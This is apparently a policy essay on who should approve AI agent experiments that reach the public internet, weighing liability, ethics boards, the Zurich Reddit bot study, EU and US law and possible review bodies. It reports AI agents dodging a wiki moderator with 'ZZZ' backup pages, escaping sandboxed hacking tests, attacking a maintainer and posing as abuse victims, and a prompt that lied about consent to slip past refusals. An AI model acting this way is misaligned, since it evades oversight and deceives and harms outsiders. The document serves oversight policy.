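Small harms often go unpunished even when everyone knows who caused them. Shavell gives the example of a precaution that costs one hundredth of the harm it would prevent. If the harm is smaller than the cost of going to court, nobody sues, so the injurer has no reason to take the precaution. The AI Village's misleading emails fit this example, since no charity would sue over one of them.

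Such harms add up across many small experiments, so a general rule, such as requiring a person to approve agents' messages to strangers, would address them with less work than reviewing each project separately.

### Who knows more about the risk

Liability leaves decisions about safety to the people running the experiment, which makes sense if they understand it best. A regulator who can't tell safe projects from dangerous ones has to set the same standard for all of them. In Shavell's model, a single standard makes people with safe projects spend too much on precautions and lets people with dangerous ones spend too little.

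A reviewer who reads each proposal can do better than a uniform standard, but still depends on what the experimenter discloses. This matters most with a large AI company, which may be testing a model that nobody outside the company has seen. A hobbyist, by contrast, knows which tools they have connected but may never have heard of the failures other people have had with them.

Shavell's paper also considers a case in which the harm is h₁ + h₂, where only the injurer knows h₁ and only the regulator knows h₂. For an agent experiment, h₁ could depend on the agents' budget and instructions, and h₂ on how often similar agents have recently broken out of their limits. A team that underestimates h₂ will take too little care even if it is rich and certain to be sued. A reviewer who collects incident reports from many teams could correct that mistake. University teams would probably benefit most,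 because they tend to be open about their plans but see only their own results.

#### Behaviour nobody predicted

Reviewers will struggle to predict how a group of agents will behave, but unpredictable behaviour is a problem for liability too. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, as a model for AI agents. That law limits liability to foreseeable harm, so a team whose agents did something nobody expected could argue that it is not liable.

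Limits like those suggested for the 500 agents don't depend on such predictions. A reviewer could have required a person to read any article MJ Rathbun wrote about someone, without foreseeing how the agent would react to a rejection. But reviewers have to think of the right limits, and will sometimes miss one. Review is therefore more useful against harms that depend on access a reviewer can see, such as an email account or a bank card, than against harms from agents finding unknown flaws in other people's software.

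### When the most optimistic team decides

Even teams that can pay and expect to be sued will sometimes make honest mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which many people can each do something that would affect everyone. Some overestimate its value and others underestimate it. Since only one of them has to act, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, even if nobody is selfish or reckless.

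If each of N teams independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful experiment to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

> P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 20 teams independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging its experiment safe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 100 teams it is more than 99 percent. Liability does little to help, because how much it deters a team depends on the team's own estimate of the danger, and a team that is sure its experiment is safe doesn't expect to pay damages.

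#### When the teams are not independent

Real teams read the same papers and often use the same models, so their mistakes will overlap. If all 20 always made the same mistake, the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 5 percent. In an intermediate case, there is a 3 percent chance that a shared mistake misleads every team, and otherwise each team independently has a 2 percent chance of making its own. Each team is still wrong about 5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 35 percent.

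Overlap between the teams' mistakes reduces the risk of a harm that can happen only once, such as revealing a dangerous technique. It doesn't reduce the expected harm from spam, which grows with each experiment, because on average one of the 20 teams goes ahead whether or not the mistakes overlap. When the mistakes overlap completely, usually no team goes ahead, but one time in 20 all of them do.

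The formula also assumes that the experiment is equally harmful whoever runs it. But a team that approves every message and watches its agents all day will probably cause less harm than one that leaves them alone for a week.

#### Ways to avoid the curse

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, become more cautious, or defer to the group. They calculate how cautious to be in one example. The true value of an action and the error in each person's estimate both follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person could act, that person should do so if their estimate is above zero, but if four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 1.

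Groups of scientists have sometimes deferred to one another. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. A few AI companies could make a similar agreement about their most dangerous experiments. Hobbyists can't easily do this, because they don't know who else is considering the same experiment.

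A review requirement reduces this problem. If each of the 20 teams also needs approval from a committee that independently makes the same mistake 5 percent of the time, the chance that any harmful experiment goes ahead falls from 64 percent to about 5 percent. But the problem returns if a rejected team can keep applying to other committees, because a team that tried 20 would have a 64 percent chance that at least one wrongly approved its experiment.

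Requiring several approvals creates the opposite problem. If five bodies must all agree, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing a good experiment, at least one will refuse it 23 percent of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a historical objection. Much progress has come from people who ignored their peers, and a rule of deferring to the group might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, but they accept that acting alone can be useful where other pressures make people too timid. A hobbyist can start an agent experiment in an evening, and there is little sign of such pressures in this field.

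### What a review costs

Liability costs little when nothing goes wrong, because the courts have nothing to do until someone is harmed. After that it is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. A review costs money every time, including for the many experiments that would have been harmless without one. That cost is trivial for a large company and affordable for most university teams, but it could easily exceed the cost of a hobbyist's whole project.

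#### Delay

The delay caused by a review may matter more than its cost. Nobody has measured this delay for agent experiments, but research ethics boards, the committees that review studies on people, offer a rough guide. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. The median time to approval was 58 days at three campuses and 85 days at the other two, where more trials also had to go through other committees. The AI Village tried a new model about every three weeks in 2025, so it would have tried about three during a 58-day review.

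Simpler studies can move faster. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed a study of how to improve health care at 14 American sites. Local researchers took an average of 45 days to submit their applications, and approval then took an average of 14 days. But a project that needs permission in many places may have to wait for the slowest. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* reports that, of 18 European countries asked to approve one genetic study, half did so within a month and six took more than six months.

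Some delays are easy to fix. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* describes a committee that took a median of 53 days per review and was repeating a scientific review the US drug regulator had already done. After training, it was as fast as the others. At the California campuses, the median fell from 103 days to 62 within three quarters, while the boards were getting monthly feedback. Part of that drop may not be real, because the study included only trials approved by the end of 2014 and so left out later applications whose reviews ran past that date.

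It therefore seems realistic to review a fairly simple agent experiment in two weeks, but a complicated one seems likely to take two months. Reviewers could reduce the problem by approving a set of limits instead of a particular model, so that the team could switch to a similar model without applying again.

#### The burden on open researchers

If only experiments needed review, a company could release agents that email strangers as a product, while a university team would need permission to study the same behaviour. This would be unfair and would discourage the people whose work teaches others the most. The obvious remedy is to apply the same threshold to products. If lawmakers aren't willing to do that, they should keep the requirements for research light. Reviewers could also give faster decisions to teams that promise to publish their logs.

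#### Moving the work elsewhere

Strict rules may push experiments towards people who don't ask permission, and liability can have a similar effect. *Governing AI Agents* warns that if courts held makers of specialised agents to a higher standard, companies such as OpenAI and Google might stop making these agents and leave the work to firms with fewer resources, whose agents might be less safe.

Researchers can also look for a more lenient reviewer. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a paper on biomedical research in China, reports that some ethics committees there, particularly at local and private medical institutions, review studies superficially and lack independence. In the US, the P3CO framework did not cover privately funded work.

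Moving an agent experiment abroad protects nobody, because the agents can email the same strangers from anywhere. The risk that teams will move is therefore a strong argument against a slow and demanding review of ordinary experiments, but a weaker one against a two-week review, because few teams would move to another country to save two weeks.

### Approval that gives false assurance

Ethics boards often disagree about the same study. For *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (2016), Gale, Hyde and Modi sent the same proposal for a trial in premature babies to 12 British committees. Most of the committees' members did not know about the exercise. Nine committees approved the proposal, and three rejected it because it would have enrolled babies unless their parents opted out.

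Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two exercises in which several committees reviewed the same study. In one, nine committees gave provisional approval to a trial of Chinese herbal medicine and six rejected it. In the other, 15 gave provisional approval to a study of sleeping boxes for babies and five rejected it. The committees reviewing the herbal trial raised 130 different themes, but only eight were common to more than half of the committees.

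If each study had a right answer, at least a quarter of the committees reviewing it got it wrong. That may make the committees look worse than they are, because Gale and colleagues had chosen features they knew might be controversial, and the committees in the other two exercises couldn't question the researchers.

Boards don't always focus on danger either. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites a study of 104 reviews at ten large American medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of cases, but half of reviews did not compare risks with benefits. A board that reviewed an agent experiment this way might correct the wording of a notice without asking whether the agents could open new email accounts.

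Some boards have failed at much more basic tasks. For GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators made up a medical device with fake specifications and asked three boards for permission to test it on people. Two refused on safety grounds. The third approved the test and recorded that the device was "probably very safe", without checking the false claim that the US drug regulator had already cleared it. The investigators also advertised a fake board, and a real medical research company asked it to approve a trial involving invasive surgery.

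It is hard to tell how much good the boards do overall. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that the two responsible federal agencies had not assessed how well the roughly 2,300 American boards protect people. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* explains that researchers can hardly run unreviewed experiments on a comparison group to find out.

Even poor reviewers could help if teams kept judging safety for themselves. Suppose that reviewers wrongly approved a quarter of harmful experiments. In the example with 20 teams, the chance that at least one team went ahead would fall from 64 percent to 22 percent. But if every team submitted the experiment without judging its safety, that chance would be more than 99 percent, which is much worse than having no review. Approval should therefore not protect a team from lawsuits, so that the team still has a reason to look for problems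 the reviewer missed.

### Lighter tools

Several cheaper measures would address part of the problem without giving anyone the power to refuse an experiment.

Registration would require operators to give their name and contact details before they start. Shambaugh would then have known whom to contact or sue over MJ Rathbun. Registering takes a few minutes, so it is reasonable to ask even hobbyists to do it. But people who want to hide won't register, and someone has to check the entries. GAO found, for example, that the US register of ethics boards needed more accurate figures on how many studies the boards reviewed.

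**Advance notice** would go to the platforms the agents are likely to use. Given notice, Matplotlib's volunteers could have replied that they didn't want code from an unsupervised agent. Liability doesn't give outsiders that choice before something happens to them. However, the operator has to know which platforms the agents will use, and the warning could spoil the study, as it might have done with Apple. A platform could avoid spoiling the study by naming one person to receive notices and keep them from the staff involved.

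Live monitoring is one of six practices that Kapoor and colleagues recommend for open-world evaluations, along with rehearsals and the release of logs. Rathbun's operator admitted giving the agent "very little guidance" from day to day, mostly short messages such as asking what code it had fixed. Someone reading its posts could have taken the attack down within hours. A group of 500 agents would write far too much for people to monitor without automated tools.

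**A duty to stop** would require the operator to halt the agents soon after learning of serious harm. Rathbun's operator let the agent run for six days and would have broken such a rule on the first. The duty doesn't require anyone to predict what the agents will do, so it is especially suitable for groups of agents. It needs some protection against false complaints, so a single unverified complaint might require the operator to pause only the activity complained about.

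**Insurance** would deal with experimenters who can't pay for the harm they cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* explains that it has to be compulsory, because people with no assets gain nothing by insuring against a debt they could never pay. Evidence from environmental accidents suggests that compulsory insurance can improve safety. In Shavell's analysis, this depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customers are. If it can, it charges careful customers less, which restores the right incentive, but otherwise full insurance makes customers less careful. An insurer could inspect an agent experiment's limits and logs fairly easily, but would struggle to set a price because there are so few past losses to base it on. It might refuse to cover the riskiest experiments, in which case it would in effect be reviewing experiments before they start.

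Shavell's model suggests that where people can pay for the harm they cause and are likely to be sued, the regulator can set a fairly low minimum standard, because the threat of a lawsuit will lead those with riskier projects to do more. Registration, monitoring and a duty to stop would probably be enough for most university and company experiments. Where people can't pay or can't be found, liability adds almost nothing, so the rules must provide nearly all the protection. The case for a full prior review is therefore strongest when an experiment could do far more damage than its operator could pay for, and when stopping the agents would come too late to prevent it.

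## What existing rules already require

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule requiring teams to get permission before releasing AI agents onto the internet. Some experiments need permission anyway because they study people, use AI for a purpose that lawmakers consider high-risk, or take place on a platform that requires its approval. These conditions often have little to do with how much harm the agents could do.

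### Research ethics boards

For an American university team, the most likely source of prior review is the university's ethics board. Under federal rules, a board must approve research on human subjects before it starts, and it can refuse. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as a living individual "about whom" an investigator does at least one of two things:

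- obtains information or biological samples through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them;
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information or samples that could identify the person.

The words "about whom" exclude many people an agent might bother. If researchers let an agent email a stranger and study only what the agent wrote, they learn about the agent, not the stranger. Rob Pike, who received the AI Village's thank-you note, probably fell outside the definition of a human subject for this reason. His address came from public records, so it was not private information either. If Sage had been collecting replies to learn how programmers react to such notes, Pike would have had a much stronger claim to be a human subject, even though the email would have been just as annoying.

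It is also unclear whether an agent's email counts as interaction, which the rules describe as contact "between investigator and subject". A board could reasonably treat the agent as the investigator's tool, like an automated questionnaire. But it will consider the question only if the researchers submit the project.

The federal requirement applies to research that a federal agency conducts or supports, though universities can choose to apply it more widely. A hobbyist or a privately funded non-profit usually needs no board review. To count as research, the work must also aim to produce "generalizable knowledge", so a company testing a product for its own purposes may not be covered.

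AI conferences ask authors a similarly narrow question. NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks in its checklist about risks to study participants and ethics board approval. *AgentFugue* (2026), a paper on groups of agents that reason together, answers that the question does not apply because the work involves no human subjects. That seems right for this paper, but a team whose agents had emailed hundreds of charities could give the same answer if it studied only the agents.

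Other researchers have avoided the problem by keeping outsiders away from their agents. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a security study of OpenClaw, the team controlled every address its agent emailed and ran the payment service in test mode, so no real money moved.

Studies of how AI affects people get much more scrutiny. Ethics committees at Oxford and MIT and a research assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute approved *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which people who had given informed consent talked to language models. But an experiment whose agents write to people who never consented may need no approval if the researchers don't study those people.

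### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

A team linked to the University of Zurich studied people without asking them, to find out whether AI could change minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who is persuaded awards the commenter a "delta".

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used 34 accounts to post more than 1,500 AI-written comments, according to Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, who analysed the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The software wrote 16 possible replies to each post, had a language model pick a winner in a tournament, and published it after a random delay. The team compared three methods:

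- **Generic:** the model saw no personal details about the poster.
- **Personalised:** other models read the poster's history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.
- **Community-aligned:** the team used a version of GPT-4o trained on past comments that had won deltas.

The accounts acted separately, so they were hardly a group. This is still the best-documented case of a university committee reviewing an experiment that exposed people to AI without their knowledge.

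#### What the ethics committee said

The lead researcher took the plan to the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences in April 2024. It was one of four proposed studies and the only one with AI bots. The committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging". In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the committee had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

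The committee's advice was good. The community banned AI-generated comments, so following the last recommendation would have kept the experiment from running as designed. But the committee's opinions were not legally binding, so its advice did not amount to a prior review.

The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The university therefore held the researchers responsible, not itself. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of Reddit users, but first had to work out whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

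#### What the bots wrote

Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers told the moderators that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it wasn't harmful. Evidently they didn't consider an invented history of abuse harmful enough to block. The same weakness exists wherever experimenters approve their own agents' messages, as Sage's staff now do in the AI Village.

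Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the released comments claimed a social, professional or personal identity for the writer. At that rate, a random sample of five comments would have about a 94 percent chance of including at least one such claim. A committee that asked to see a few comments in the first week would probably have noticed the problem.

The team also gave its models false information. The prompt for profiling users, which 404 Media quotes, said that the users had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about privacy. A provider that relies on its model to refuse unethical requests can't do much about false claims in a prompt.

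Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) reports that the bots were three to six times as persuasive as people. This figure is hard to interpret because the bots could claim whatever life story suited the argument, and may have succeeded as much by lying as by reasoning.

#### Reaction and outcome

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the community on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university, which replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher. The university refused to block publication because it considered the insights important and risks such as trauma "minimal", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

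Many researchers disagreed. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people in the community may stop debating honestly if they suspect that the other side is a bot. A review that counted only the harm to individual readers would miss this damage to the community.

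Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. The researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The ethics committee promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments.

The researchers argued that the study was impossible if people knew they were talking to AI. But OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of discussions from the same community, without posting anything. That method can't show whether a live poster would change their mind, but a committee should have asked how much a live experiment would add.

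#### What a stronger committee could have done

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons she would have checked that the risks were no greater than those of daily life, that no other method could answer the question, and that the knowledge was worth the lack of consent. In her view, the researchers should then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils.

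Hurst admitted she might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist. Getting the moderators' permission would have helped, since they know what their community discusses and can watch for trouble. They were also willing to work with researchers and had a list of earlier studies they had taken part in.

Experimenters have a harder time knowing whom to ask beforehand when agents choose their own contacts. The Zurich team knew which community it would enter, but Sage didn't know that its agents would write to Pike.

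### What approval the other experiments had

The AI Village does not appear to have had outside approval. One of its projects looked like ordinary human-subjects research, because the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed. The old definitions fit this project badly, since the federal rules describe an investigator as "professional or student" and the agents were neither.

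***Agents of Chaos*** came from a university laboratory, but it started as a "fun weekend experiment", according to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*. The paper's ethics statement is about the concentration of power over AI and does not mention a review board. The testers were volunteers and the study was mainly about the agents, so a board might have decided it had no jurisdiction.

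The team did expose some people to the agents before those tests began. Shapira and colleagues gave the agents the names of other laboratory members, with instructions to find their addresses and send greetings, and the replies were warm. Greeting a colleague is harmless, but the same setup let agents act with "no per-action human approval", according to the project's website. In a weekend experiment, researchers can give agents email accounts and unrestricted access to a computer before anyone thinks of writing a proposal.

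CRUX had 17 collaborators from universities, government, civil society and industry, but it does not appear to have sought approval for its App Store experiment from anyone outside the team. Apple's approval covered only the app.

**Moltbook** needed no research approval because its launch was not research. People who later study its posts may not need much either. Jaidka and Ahmed considered their own analysis of the Zurich comments exempt from board review because bots had written them. Even research on human posts often goes without review: a 2021 study found that only 13.9 percent of papers using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or something similar, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*

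### Laws written for AI

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before a product goes on the market, unless the tests take place in real-world conditions. A university could still argue that its agents exist only for research, but this is less convincing when they run on a commercial model.

If a team loses the exemption, the Act requires approval for its real-world tests only when the system is high-risk, which mainly means that its use is on a list that includes recruitment, education, credit and policing. The list does not include sending thank-you notes.

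Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in San Francisco in which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop and told it to make a profit. Luna's job included hiring staff, which would probably make it high-risk under European rules. An agent that only ordered stock and set prices would not be high-risk.

For a high-risk test, the developer must send a plan to a national authority, which normally has 30 days to object. Participants must usually give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Whether this review is required depends on the intended use of a particular system, regardless of how many agents the experiment includes.

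The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the testing rules. The EU has since moved to postpone the main obligations on listed high-risk systems to December 2027. The delay matters little for most of the experiments described so far, because they would not count as high-risk.

Other parts of the Act apply more widely. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. From August 2026, developers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Zurich bots would not have met this requirement, but the note to Pike probably would have, because the agent signed it "Claude Opus 4.5".

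Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. These duties cover the model and don't require the provider to approve each group of agents that a customer builds with it.

#### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before they release a new model, but they don't need the state's approval.

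The law covers some of what happens before release. A large developer must assess catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law is therefore more relevant to the 2026 leaks than one that covers only public releases.

But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so a break-in that only exposes data might not have to be reported.

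New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws regulate the companies that build the largest models, so neither would apply to Sage, a university laboratory or the hobbyist behind MJ Rathbun.

### Older laws that apply to agents

**Computer misuse law** punishes unauthorised access to other people's systems. In the United States, prosecutors generally have to show that the access was intentional. That is easy to show if an operator told an agent to break into a company, but much harder if the operator believed the test was sealed off from outside systems. The law applies regardless of the number of agents, and only after a break-in.

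**Spam law** is a poor fit for the emails that have caused most of the complaints. The American CAN-SPAM Act lets a business email strangers without their consent, as long as the message is honest about its origin and offers a way to opt out. Most of its rules cover only commercial messages, which excludes thank-you notes and may exclude a charity's appeal to try a free tool. European rules also focus on marketing emails but are stricter, usually requiring consent before someone sends them to individuals.

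**Privacy law** can apply before an experiment begins. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must assess the likely effects before handling personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. If it can't reduce the risk enough, it must consult the regulator before starting. Secret profiling like the Zurich team's should trigger an assessment. An agent that sends a few emails to public addresses probably wouldn't, even if the emails were full of false claims.

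These laws protect outsiders from particular kinds of harm, and someone usually has to notice the harm and complain. None requires anyone to examine how a group of agents might behave together.

### Company and platform rules

#### Model providers

The leading AI companies have safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. The company itself usually decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Because the frameworks focus mainly on the abilities of individual models, they can miss abilities that appear only in a group, like those OpenAI noticed after the Hugging Face incident.

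That incident happened during a test, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have applied in time. In October 2026, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) still called for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". California's reporting duty covers part of this gap for the largest developers, but those developers still judge their own tests.

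Customers of an AI provider have to follow its usage terms. Jaidka and Ahmed note that OpenAI's terms restrict false online engagement and require customers to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system. The Zurich team used GPT-4o to write some of its comments and disclosed nothing, yet the experiment ran for four months. Terms like these can give a provider grounds to close an account, but the provider first has to find out what the customer is doing.

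The team also used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, whose developer can't cut off anyone who has already downloaded it.

#### Platforms

Platforms can better protect their own users. Reddit's rules forbid misleading impersonation, and r/ChangeMyView's rules were stricter. But 404 Media reports that Reddit learned of the experiment only after it finished. A rule against bots works as prior review only if the experimenter asks for permission or the platform can block the bots automatically.

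A platform's rules also apply only on that platform. Reddit can ban 34 accounts, but it can't stop the same operator from sending emails. Even the staff of a well-run platform can see only part of an experiment whose agents use several services at once.

### Standards for agents

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Shapira and colleagues write that its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security, and they see their experiment as evidence that such standards are needed.

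A good identity standard could also let outsiders reliably trace any agent's emails to its operator. An authorisation standard could limit what an agent may do on another agent's instructions, making it harder for one compromised agent to control a whole group.

NIST began by asking for public comments on agent security and publishing a concept paper on agent identity. Its standards are normally voluntary, so they won't create a duty to seek approval unless a law, contract or platform requires them. Shapira and colleagues doubt that current agents can support such standards, because the agents have no reliable way to tell whose instructions to follow.

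### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Approver | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ethics board rules | Federally supported research about people | University or other review board, before the start | Strangers whom agents contact but researchers don't study |
| Zurich faculty committee in 2024 | A researcher's proposal | None; the committee only advised | The researchers could ignore the advice |
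| EU AI Act, real-world testing | Test of a listed high-risk system | National authority, before the start | Most agents that send emails or buy things |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | A very powerful model | None; the provider assesses its own risks | Groups of agents that customers build |
| California and New York laws | A very large developer | None; the developer publishes plans and reports incidents | Small operators and harm below the catastrophic level |
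| EU data protection law | High-risk use of personal data | Usually none; the regulator must be consulted if a high risk remains | False or unwanted messages that use little personal data |
| Computer misuse and spam laws | Unauthorised access or commercial email | None; penalties come afterwards | Unintended break-ins and non-commercial messages |
| Company safety frameworks | Dangerous abilities in a model | The company itself | Abilities that appear only in groups |
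| Model providers' usage terms | A forbidden use | None in most cases; the provider can close an account | Customers who lie or use downloaded models |
| Platform terms | Activity on the platform | The platform or its moderators, if anyone asks | Undetected bots and agents that use many services |
| NIST agent standards | Voluntary adoption | None | No duty to adopt them |

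## Who should approve an experiment

A good approver understands AI agents, has no stake in the experiment and can stop it if it goes wrong. It also has authority over private and foreign projects, and decides before the models go out of date. No existing organisation meets all five criteria. The ratings below are rough, and some depend on laws that don't exist.

| Candidate | Knowledge of agents | Independence | Power to stop | Private and foreign work | Speed |
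|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own team | High | None | High | Wherever operators are willing | Hours |
| University board | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Very little | Weeks or months |
| Independent expert panel | High | High, depending on who pays | None of its own | By agreement | Days or weeks |
| Model provider | High | Low | High | Wide, except for open-weight models | Hours or days |
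| Platform or community | Mixed | High | Only on its own site | Anyone who uses the site | Days |
| Government AI institute | High | Moderate | Low so far | By agreement | Weeks |
| Single national body | Depends on its staff | High if separate from funders | High, with new laws | Private work at home, little abroad | Weeks or months |

### What each candidate offers

The operator's own team knows which accounts and tools its agents have, and can approve changes outside working hours. Its approval is enough for many small projects. But the team wants the experiment to go ahead. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) points out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to keep live Ebola virus safe. It also gives the pressure to publish quickly as one reason why voluntary assessment of biological AI models won't be enough.

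University boards already have the power to refuse research. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, proposed a new committee for AI, modelled mainly on the biosafety committees that oversee work with modified organisms. This model suits agents better than an ordinary ethics board, because a biosafety committee considers what could escape from a laboratory even when the research does not study people. Jordan also proposed matching the level of review to the risk. However, few university committees have members who have run a group of agents, and none has authority over hobbyists.

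An independent panel could bring in experts who don't work on the project. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) calls for certifying agents' safety before deployment, which such a panel could do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to investigate. But Redwood got them because OpenAI cooperated, and a panel without legal powers can't demand records or stop a run. A panel funded by applicants' fees would also have a reason to be lenient, so a shared fund should pay for it.

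The platform or community that the agents will enter knows its own members and usually gains nothing from the experiment. But its power is limited, as the German wiki incident showed. Willison's timeline describes a moderator who was deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order. The agents noticed and made backup copies whose names started with "ZZZ". They stopped a few days later, presumably because OpenAI shut them down. Researchers then found traces of what seemed to be OpenAI's agents on 12 more websites (Fortune, 2026), so no single platform could have given permission for all of them.

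#### Government institutes

Government AI institutes have staff who test the most capable models. When AISI's security team noticed strange data transfers during the institute's hacking tests in July 2026, it ended every run within an hour of the alert. But it caught the problem through general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the agents live. AISI was the operator in that case, and government institutes, like companies, should not approve their own experiments.

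The American institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, written before the institute took this name, praises its experts as a trusted resource for leading AI companies. The institute's independence is less secure. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that White House officials pushed out a new director after four days because of ties to Anthropic, and that the institute had no permanent legal standing. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

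The US government has a fairly quick arrangement for new models, with up to 30 days to test them before release. But the arrangement is voluntary, its text isn't public and its thresholds are classified, as The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports. Although there are good reasons to keep some details of hacking tests secret, a university team planning an experiment would need to know the standard it had to meet.

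#### A single national body

One national body could collect incident reports from everyone and prevent teams from seeking out a lenient reviewer. Jordan traces an early version of the idea to Ryan Calo, who suggested a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. Biosafety specialists have proposed similar bodies for their own field. The Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) recommends an agency separate from any that funds, conducts or promotes the research. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* would give the agency authority over research regardless of who funds it.

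A national body can carry out inspections as well as read proposals. IAPS's *Catching bugs* considers the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins as a model for regulating AI. The programme requires laboratories to register with the government and submit to inspections, and its overall effect seems to have been positive.

The main danger is that the body reviewing experiments will be slow and have the wrong members. Issues in Science and Technology (2025) notes that under the Senate's bill on risky research, only one of nine reviewers would have a biosafety background. It also criticises the bill for concentrating on fixed targets such as pathogens and laboratory access. A fixed list of dangerous AI models would be out of date within months. Setting up a review body also takes time, and the one for pathogen research has been delayed.

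A national body has little power abroad, but publishers could extend its influence. Inglesby and Lipsitch suggested that journals consider research on enhanced pathogens, regardless of who funded it, only if the researchers report how it was reviewed. AI conferences could set the same condition for experiments on strangers. This would affect foreign and private researchers who want to publish, but not hobbyists who don't.

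### When the model provider is also the experimenter

A model provider can stop most experiments almost at once by cutting off access, and Anthropic has begun to use this power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that after the July incidents, the company paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them within about a month, having asked the testers to commit to new practices:

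- Give the agents no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the test environment under close supervision.
- Check that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around the rules.
- State in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed.
- Run a live monitor that alerts a person and ends the run if an agent breaks those limits.

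These would make a good checklist for any reviewer of a sealed experiment. But they don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards on, so a project like the AI Village wouldn't have to follow them.

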